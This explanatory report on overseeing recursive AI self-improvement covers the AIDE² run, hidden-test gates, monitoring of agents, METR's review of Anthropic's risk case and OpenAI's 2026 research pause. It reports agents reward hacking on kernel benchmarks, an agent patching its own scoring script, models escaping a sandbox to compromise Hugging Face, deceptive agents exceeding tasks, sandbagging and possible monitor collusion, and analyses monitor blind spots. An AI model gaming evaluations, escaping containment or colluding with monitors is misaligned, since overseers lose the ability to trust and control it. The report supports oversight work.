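The company Weco AI built AIDE², a system in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites another agent's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of the system without human intervention. Only the software around the second agent changed, while the language models stayed the same.

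After each rewrite, the new version of the agent worked through a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget. It could see one score while it worked, but a second score, from data it never saw, determined whether it replaced the old version. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two more complete runs, two and four rewrites passed.

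The researchers then used four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Agent built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

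The final agent beat the starting one on all four tests. Its leads over the human-built agent on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. The weather result is the most surprising because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from a single task.

The hidden score affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible score. A loop that relied on the visible score could have accepted them.

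To measure reward hacking, the researchers had the agents speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then ran the kernel in a real training run and counted it as a hack if it crashed or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (about 21 of only 38 test cases) to 32% for the final one (about 12), compared with 39% for the human-built agent (about 15). The measure also counts kernels written in good faith that happened to work badly in a real model.

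Hidden tests may have contributed to the fall, since tricks that raise only the visible score earn nothing on them. But Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall, and they did not report a comparison run without hidden tests. About a third of the cases still counted as hacks after the fall.

The human-built agent proposed every rewrite during the eight days, so these results don't show that the improved agent is better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the version from step 47 propose rewrites and compared it with the human-built agent, with both starting from the same code. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 for the self-improved version and 0.782 for the human-built agent. The self-improved version reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the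 runs varied too much to show that it was more efficient, and more runs would have been too expensive.

### Why the best of many changes looks better than it is

Suppose agents try 100 changes, all worthless, and the test has a random error of one point, meaning that about two thirds of scores land within a point of the truth. By chance, the best of the 100 will appear to gain about 2.5 points on average. The best of ten would appear to gain about 1.5 points, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A developer that runs more agents therefore gets more impressive results even if no agent finds a real improvement.

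If the developer accepts only gains of more than two points, there is still a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 worthless changes will pass. The developer can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh questions and ignoring its first score. On average, the winner will show no gain in the second test. Averaging the two scores would leave an apparent gain of about 1.25 points, because the developer chose the winner for its high first score.

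If the winner has to gain two points again on the second test, a worthless change gets through in only about 2% of cycles. Over 100 such cycles, there is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single falsely accepted rewrite can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction, because every later rewrite starts from it.

### How flaws build up

A harmful change that lasts is more serious than a worthless one, which mostly wastes effort. Even a small chance of accepting a lasting harmful change adds up over many cycles. If each cycle independently has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting flaw, the chance of at least one in 100 cycles is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

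| Chance of a lasting flaw per cycle | After 10 cycles | After 100 cycles | After 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

At 120 days each, 100 cycles would take 33 years, giving people plenty of time to look for problems, but at 10 days each they would take less than three years. Keeping the total risk over 100 cycles below 5% would require keeping the risk per cycle below about one in 2,000.

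The calculation assumes the risk stays the same. A flaw that weakens the evaluator would make every later flaw more likely to pass, so the real total could be much worse.

Harmless leftovers also make harmful ones harder to find. The final AIDE² agent contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. The researchers replayed the rule on the benchmark runs and found that it had never changed a choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the agent improve its performance and which do nothing.

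### Hidden tests and fresh replication

Hiding the questions is not enough if the improving system can learn about them from its scores. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE that tells the system only whether it accepted a change. Even these decisions reveal something, so REUSE also demands stronger evidence as the run continues. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly:

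smallest improvement = √(2 × d × L ÷ n)

Here n is the number of test tasks, d is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and L measures how strict the test is and grows with each round and each accepted change. Suppose the test has 10,000 tasks, the two versions differ on 10% of them, and each round has up to eight candidates. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, the method can detect a gain of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, a gain has to be about 3.1 points to be detected. Late in a long run, the method will therefore reject many real but small improvements.

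Sun and colleagues tested REUSE for 200 rounds, with a language model proposing changes to a program that classifies forest data. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by the other methods they tested were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

The method avoided false acceptances with almost no loss of performance, but it didn't produce a better system. *TAME* (2026) cites a study by Hu and Tang that also found that the statistical gates it tested led to no higher final scores than keeping whatever scores higher. A developer that cares only about the final score therefore has little reason to adopt such a gate, but an overseer does have a reason, because the gate limits how many unproven changes end up in the system.

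It is also easy to make a gate too strict. *SGM* (2025), which proposes another such gate, notes that rejecting every change is a trivial way to avoid mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tries to let more useful changes through by limiting the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss of performance. At a rate of 5%, ten of every 200 accepted updates would be harmful on average. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant, but it is a poor standard for a system that trains its own successor.

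These guarantees cover only the kind of task in the test. If the test measures the wrong thing, a system that gets better at the wrong thing will still pass a statistical gate with high confidence. Replication on different material can reveal this. Wen and colleagues set aside harder or different questions for a second check, but methods that exploited shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also passed it. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. Someone has to keep making those datasets, and each one becomes less useful once its results start to guide the search.

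### Who controls the evaluator

Lenat's protected code and the standing rules in Amazon's system both apply the principle that a system being improved should not be able to change how it is measured. In practice, a separate team should own the questions, the answers, the scoring code and the machines that run it. Agents should submit their work and receive as little information back as possible.

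The AIDE² run shows why this matters even when an agent behaves well. A hidden scoring script had a bug that made it fail every test case if any one failed, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But an agent that can change how an evaluation behaves could also make it easier, and no one could tell from the score alone which it had done. The agent should report such a bug to the team that owns the script and let them fix it.

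A test can still be flawed when a separate team owns it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists the answer key among the places where errors enter, along with the judge, the scoring software and the way the improving system responds to them. An evaluation team that reports to the manager of a late model may also face pressure to relax the test.

The team will have to replace tests as models outgrow them, and AI systems can help with this under tight limits. Iacob and colleagues let their system develop new judges but keep the current one frozen between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system compares the new judges with the current one on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and replaces the current judge only if a new one is better with reasonable statistical confidence. The system then erases every score the old judge gave. When the researchers kept the old scores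 in a control experiment, a new judge barely changed the rankings.

They also used this process to correct a bias. Their AI reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so the system rewarded new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. These results come from short runs. The known answers stop the judge from drifting, but they also limit it, because a challenger can't win by being better at something those answers don't measure.

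### Comparison with older versions

Most loops compare each new version only with the one before it, so they can miss a slow decline. Suppose every version is 0.1 points worse than the last at following safety instructions, and the test can't detect a difference smaller than one point. Each comparison would show no decline, but after 50 cycles the system would be five points worse. Comparing it with the version from 50 cycles earlier would reveal the loss. *TAME* describes a system, SEA, that does something similar by checking how far each new version falls below the best past result on a small set of tasks.

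A developer can also use older versions to detect drift in a judge. The developer can keep a set of old answers that people have graded and have each new judge grade them again. If the scores go up, the judge has changed, because the answers are the same. The developer can also have an old judge grade new work, though it may no longer be capable enough to understand it.

The developer has to keep the old versions working, along with the software and data they need, and store them where agents can't edit them. People also have to choose which old version to trust. If that version already has a flaw, the new one has probably inherited it, and comparing the two won't reveal the flaw.

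## Monitoring agents whose work people do not read

Hidden tests and comparisons with older versions let a developer judge what agents produce, but not how they produce it. An agent could use a password without permission and still hand in good code that passes these checks. Human colleagues used to notice such things by working next to each other. Monitors, automated systems that check what agents do, now have to detect most of them.

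People could not monitor these agents by hand. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's September release, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on the company's most-used internal platform alone. If approving every action of 100 agents takes 17 people, approving every action of 30,000 agents would take about 5,000 people.

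### Checking before an action and reviewing afterwards

One kind of monitor checks each action before it happens and can block it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. It then built a monitor of this kind, called auto mode, which catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it takes effect, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

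Anthropic later compared this kind of check with human approval in a trial with 1,053 paid testers. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a summary of the results by the software vendor Unless, reports that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. These results strongly support using the automated check, at least for commands, but it may catch a smaller share of subtler problems, such as a misleading change to an experiment.

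A blocking monitor also has to decide quickly, without knowing what the agent will do next. The other kind of monitor reads the record after the work is over. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system of this kind that OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session, the model examines the agent's internal reasoning and the tools it used, looking for behaviour that conflicts with the user's wishes or the company's security rules. It sends suspicious cases to people.

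Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets the monitor see all of it, and the developer can use a slower, more capable model because no agent is waiting for an answer. However, the agent has already acted by then. In 2026 Anthropic searched its old records for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company discovered one incident from January only in August. A developer producing a new model every ten days would have built about twenty successors in that time, and any of them might depend on the affected work.

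A developer needs both blocking monitors and later review. A blocking monitor should check actions that people can't easily reverse before the agent takes them, and a later review can look for problems that only show up over a whole session. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, treats the two separately. It counts sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and AI models that check actions as blocking measures.

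### How a case reaches a person

Anything a monitor flags as suspicious is usually checked again before a person sees it. In a typical arrangement, a cheap model scans every transcript (the record of one agent's session) and flags some of them. A more capable model reads those and discards most, and people see the rest. Anthropic's search used two stages like this, and the first flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about one in 52.

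Park reports that in August, people at Anthropic reviewed about 50 cases a week from its routine monitoring. At that rate, reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have taken about 3,500 years, so Anthropic used its own models to examine them, with interpretability tools that analyse what happens inside a model.

How much people can learn from the 50 weekly reviews depends on how many transcripts the monitors flag. If the monitors flag 100,000 a week, people review one in 2,000, and AI systems make the final decision on the other 99,950.

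| Flagged transcripts that people read, out of 100,000 a week | Cases | Staff needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 50 | About one working day |
| One in 100 | 1,000 | About four people full time |
| All of them | 100,000 | About 417 people full time |

Developers are unlikely to hire 417 people to review cases, but four more reviewers would be a small expense for a leading developer and could read twenty times as many cases. Ten minutes may be too short for a difficult case, but spending an hour on each of 1,000 cases would still take only 25 people.

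An overseer should also find out why people review 50 cases a week. They may be reviewing every case above a fixed threshold of seriousness, or only as many as they have time for. If agents did more work and the number of serious cases doubled, a fixed threshold would produce about twice as many reviews. If staff time sets the limit, people would still review 50 a week, and a larger share of serious cases would go unread.

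Each stage also misses some serious incidents. If the first model flags 80% of them, the second passes on half of those, and people recognise 90% of what they receive, the whole system catches 36% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). A developer that published only the first figure would make its monitoring look more than twice as good as it is. The second stage deserves particular attention because it filters out cases that nobody normally reviews afterwards.

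Work is harder to follow when agents divide it among themselves. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so the monitoring system has to combine the connected transcripts before deciding whether a person should see them.

How long cases wait for review matters as well as how many there are. Anthropic's proposed measures include how long a review takes and what share of cases the monitors escalate. An average wait would hide the worst delays. If a team handles 49 trivial cases within an hour each and leaves one serious case for a month, its average wait is about 15 hours. Overseers should therefore ask for the waiting times of serious cases separately.

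### What a low blocking rate can mean

Park also reports that all agent actions passed through a monitor in August, and that the monitors blocked 0.002% of them, or about one in 50,000. If 30,000 agents each took one action a minute, they would take a billion actions in just over three weeks, and at August's blocking rate the monitors would block about 20,000 of them.

It is tempting to conclude that the agents almost always behave well. But the blocking rate depends on three things:

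blocking rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. One published number can't determine three unknown ones. All the invented cases in this table produce 20,000 blocks in a billion actions:

| Situation | Harmful actions tried | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
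|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave well and the monitor is jumpy | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 19,100 |
| The monitor is good and mostly right | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The monitor misses nine in ten | 190,000 | 19,000 | 171,000 | 1,000 |

The number of missed actions differs by a factor of 1,710 between the first case and the last. A falling block rate would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. If the monitor blocks less after a developer switches to a new model, the model might be taking fewer actions that should be blocked, or the monitor might no longer recognise them.

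Agents sometimes misbehave in ways that a monitor should catch. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agents both exceeded the task and used some deception. The list doesn't provide the missing value of h, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many agent actions they came from.

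A developer can estimate the unknown quantities in other ways, most usefully by planting imitation incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 160 out of 200, its detection rate for incidents of that kind is about 80%, give or take six percentage points. People can also check a random sample of blocked actions to estimate what share of the blocks were justified. If half of the 20,000 blocks were justified, the agents tried about 12,500 harmful actions (10,000 ÷ 0.8), and the monitor missed about 2,500 of them.

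This estimate depends on the quality of the imitations. People can plant only the kinds of incident they have thought of, and a monitor may do much worse on others. That is a reason to have outsiders design some of the tests. Park lists independent third-party testing and published detection rates for known misbehaviour among the things outside verification would need.

Reading a random sample of transcripts that no monitor flagged could reveal problems that nobody had imagined, but, like comprehension audits, it is unlikely to catch rare ones. If reviewers read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 contains a problem. Showing that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take 150,000 transcripts, or 58 years at that pace. Sampling is still worth doing because it would quickly reveal a widespread problem that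 the monitors consistently miss.

A coverage figure of 100% applies only to the systems that the developer counted, and monitoring can be off on others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which look for dangerous requests from people, did not run on any traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both logging and blocking. Anyone who checked those platforms for flags would have found none in eleven months, and could easily have concluded that there was no misuse.

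*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes outside testing that found gaps in what OpenAI's monitors covered. OpenAI has since widened that coverage. An overseer should therefore ask for a list of every place where agents run, drawn up by someone outside the monitoring team, and compare it with the list of places the monitors cover.

### Monitors from the same model family

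Developers tend to use their own models as monitors, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Models in one family share much of their training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. If an agent treats a harmful change to an experiment as harmless, a monitor with the same training may do so too. More computing power won't help if the monitor still reaches the same wrong conclusion after a careful reading of the transcript.

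The damage is easiest to see when a developer adds a second monitor. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, a first monitor that catches 90% misses 100. The second monitor's overall score matters less than how it does on those 100:

| Second monitor | Share it catches when working alone | Still missed after both |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, with mostly the same blind spots | 90% | 80 |
| Another provider, with unrelated mistakes | 70% | 30 |
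| Another provider, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 10 |

When people do not read an agent's work, a weaker monitor from another provider is more useful than a stronger one from the agent's own model family, because it is less likely to share the agent's mistakes. This is the main argument for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal to have a second provider's model check agents' actions. The Centre also worries about collusion between a monitor and an agent, which would be worse than shared mistakes because the monitor would detect the problem and let it through.

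The arguments against using a second provider's monitor are mostly practical but serious. The second provider is usually a competitor, and its monitor would have to read unreleased research. If the developer withholds the agents' internal reasoning to protect its secrets, the outside monitor loses some of the best evidence. It will also have less information about the developer's code and tools, so it may raise more false alarms. When either monitor can block an action, false alarms from both add up.

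The two providers' monitors may also tend to make the same mistakes, because leading models learn from much of the same public text and developers copy one another's methods. A developer could test this by running both monitors on the same planted incidents and counting how many both miss. If each monitor misses 10% of the incidents and their mistakes are independent, about 1% should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second provider adds little.

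Part of the confidentiality problem is fairly easy to solve. The developer could run a model whose weights another company has published on the developer's own machines, so that no transcript leaves the company. This model may be less capable than the developer's own, but as the table shows, a weaker monitor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. For the most dangerous actions, the developer can also rely on fixed rules that involve no AI judgement, such as those in the Centre's proposed gateway.

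### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Shared blind spots also affect Anthropic's argument about its own models. The *Risk Report* concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had previously rated the risk very low.

When harm is still reversible, one reason for this conclusion is that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once. Monitors would cover many of its attempts and probably catch at least one, and staff could then step in. As with comprehension audits, the chance of catching at least one rises quickly with the number of attempts. Even a monitor with only an 18% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of ten about 86% of the time.

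But this calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the monitor misses the first attempt because of a blind spot, it will probably miss the next nine for the same reason, and the chance of catching any of the ten stays close to 18%. The argument also can't cover permanent harm from a single successful attempt. Anthropic makes a separate argument for that case, and another for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse work than it could. Sandbagging is difficult to tell from ordinary poor work.

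In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of the case. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

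Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

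The reason METR gives for the low risk will not hold if models keep improving. A developer that relies on its models being unable to do serious harm has to show this again for each successor. Once it can no longer show this, it will need monitors that work against the more capable model. Before the successor takes over the old model's work and permissions, the developer should test the monitors on planted incidents produced with the successor's help, because detection rates measured on the old model's behaviour could be badly out of date by then.

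## Slowing or halting the cycle

Testing the monitors on a successor helps only if somebody can hold the successor back when the monitors fail. How much has to stop depends on the problem. A developer can pause one training run, withdraw a model from research work, or pause development across the company. Several developers can also agree to slow down.

| Action | Who can order it | What has to stop | What people can restore | Who should allow a restart |
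|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing one run | A monitor or any engineer on duty | The run's agents, every agent they started, and their queued jobs | Code, permissions and the last clean copy of the model | Somebody outside the team that owns the run |
| Withdrawing a model from research | The head of research or of safety | Every research job the model does, including judging and monitoring | The older model, if it still works | Whoever approved the model's promotion, on new evidence |
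| Pausing a company's development | The chief executive or the board | Training, large experiments and agents' work on new capabilities | Older models and training recipes | The board, preferably with an outside body's consent |
| Coordinated slowdown | Companies by agreement, or governments by law or treaty | The same activities at every participant | Very little, because everyone keeps what they have learned | A body that all participants accept |

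As in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's plan, stopping should take less authority than restarting.

### Freezing a run with many agents

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is a good rule because it applies even when they are unsure whether the alarm is real.

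Agents can do a lot in the hour before the pause, though. A hundred agents that each take one action a minute would take 6,000 actions. In Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, the contest collapsed about half an hour after one agent found a way to cheat. Freezing a run therefore can't replace monitors that block dangerous actions.

The order in which staff shut things down also matters. They should first prevent agents from starting other agents or submitting new jobs, since otherwise the remaining agents can replace the ones that staff have stopped. Next they should revoke passwords and cut off network access, and then suspend the agents and their jobs. Suspending rather than deleting them preserves the files and memory that investigators will need.

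Staff may not know where every agent is, so they can give agents passwords that expire after, say, ten minutes unless a central system renews them. If staff switch off the renewals, even an agent nobody has found loses access within ten minutes. But a training job that needs no password will keep running until somebody stops it on the cluster.

Rolling back the work depends on what the developer has kept. Suppose a system saves a copy of a model in training every six hours, and investigators learn that an agent corrupted the training data 50 hours ago. The developer has to return to the last copy from before the change, and loses between 50 and 56 hours of training. If it deletes copies after two days, it has no clean one left. Developers should therefore keep copies for longer than it usually takes them to discover a problem. That can be a long time. Anthropic, for example, took seven months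 to find a January incident.

A developer cannot undo some effects of its AI systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could restore its own machines, but it could not undo what its models had done on Hugging Face's.

### Withdrawing a model from research

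To withdraw a model, a developer has to find every job it does. Besides writing code, the model may review other agents' changes, filter training data and grade experiments. If it also monitors other agents, removing it everywhere at once would leave the remaining agents unwatched. The developer needs an older model that can take over these jobs, and should rehearse the switch, since tools built for the newer model may not work with the older one.

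Dealing with the model's finished work is harder. If the withdrawn model wrote 80% of the changes for eight weeks on the team that merges 800 changes a week, 5,120 of its changes would be in place. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one person 64 working weeks, and deleting them would break any later work that depends on them. The team would have to start by reviewing changes to training, evaluators and monitors, and accept some risk from the rest.

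If the model has been helping to train a successor, that training run should stop too. Otherwise, the successor may inherit the fault that led to the model's withdrawal and then take over the same work.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of a leading developer stopping part of its own research. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

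A second trigger came from a capability test. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

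OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs went ahead under tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI also built a test modelled on the incident. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Testing for the behaviour that caused a pause is an obvious step before a restart, but passing such a test provides little assurance about failures that nobody has seen yet.

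The pause shows that a company can stop its riskiest work without closing down all of its research, and can restart that work in stages. OpenAI had a lot of discretion, since it ordered the pause, chose what to include, wrote the conditions for ending it and decided that the conditions had been met. OpenAI paused in response to a security incident and a cybersecurity threshold, so the pause is not evidence that a company would stop because AI was doing too much of its research.

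Anthropic did not follow. Axios reports that the company said its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. In November, however, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

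### Thresholds for AI research

Developers should agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, because they will have strong commercial reasons to continue when the time comes. Three leading developers have set thresholds for AI research in their safety frameworks. In the table, OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has since said it will revise its framework.

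| Developer | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause | Risk reports and stronger safeguards, but no automatic pause |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
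| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost | The same, at a higher level of security |

OpenAI's threshold is the only one that leads directly to a halt, but one of its two indicators would come very late. That indicator requires new model generations to arrive at five times the 2024 speed for "several months", and OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. If "several months" means twelve weeks, three new generations would arrive before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The other indicator, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but people would have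 to agree on what counts as superhuman.

The wording of a threshold can decide whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic's policy used to refer to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When Anthropic clarified the definition, it acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated in March that AI had made them about four times as productive, which would easily meet the productivity threshold. Doubling the rate of progress would require researchers to work about 5.3 times as fast, according to Redwood Research's formula.

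Anthropic has also weakened its policy on what happens when it reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 it released a substantially different version, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as rolling back the commitment to pause. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on risk reports with external review, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. An overseer can therefore no longer assume that Anthropic will stop development or deployment when it crosses a threshold.

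### How Anthropic's confidence fell during 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR reviewed the report and judged in May that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had weaknesses as evidence, and METR found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The broader problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

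METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but that further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the model, but had not shown it when it published its case. The evidence that reassured METR would have arrived too late for a decision about release. If a pause depends on such a case, the rule should therefore specify what happens when reviewers find the case unproven.

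Meanwhile, the tests were becoming less useful. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about twelve hours two years later. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% to nearly the maximum score in fifteen months. A developer could use such tests to argue that models were incapable of doing research on their own only while the models still failed them.

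At that doubling time, a review also goes out of date quickly. Task length grows by about 70% in three months, roughly the time between Anthropic's February report and METR's response. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low rather than very low. After METR estimated in November that progress had roughly doubled in speed, a company could reasonably have treated its research threshold as crossed. Anthropic delayed its next model that month, but it cited security and alignment, not the threshold.

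Some researchers doubt that any precise threshold can work. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in 2026, and respondents were sceptical about defining effective red lines. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI, but even if the sample had been random, the true share among all researchers could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%.

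OpenAI's "Critical" threshold shows why it is hard to define a trigger for slowing down. "Fully automated AI research" is close to what people fear, but hard to recognise. "A generation of progress in four weeks" is easier to measure, but might miss a dangerous process. I think this is a good argument against relying on a single number, but not against having triggers at all. A developer can also agree to stop when its oversight fails, for example if its monitors catch fewer than 80% of planted incidents or a team fails a comprehension audit on work that affects a successor. Neither test requires measuring how close an intelligence explosion is. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of automation but have not said what results would make them slow down.

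### A compulsory wait between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could get longer over time.

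If each model builds the next in c days, and must then wait w days before its own successor can begin, the number of generations a year is:

generations = 365 ÷ (c + w)

A 30-day cycle with no wait can run about 12 times a year. Adding a 75-day wait, the middle of the proposed range, to each cycle cuts that to about 3.5 (365 ÷ 105).

| Time to build a model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
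|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 4.8 |

A fixed wait is attractive mainly because it slows fast cycles much more than slow ones. However quickly AI does the work, a 75-day wait keeps the number of generations below five a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would also slow a highly automated process a great deal, but it would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

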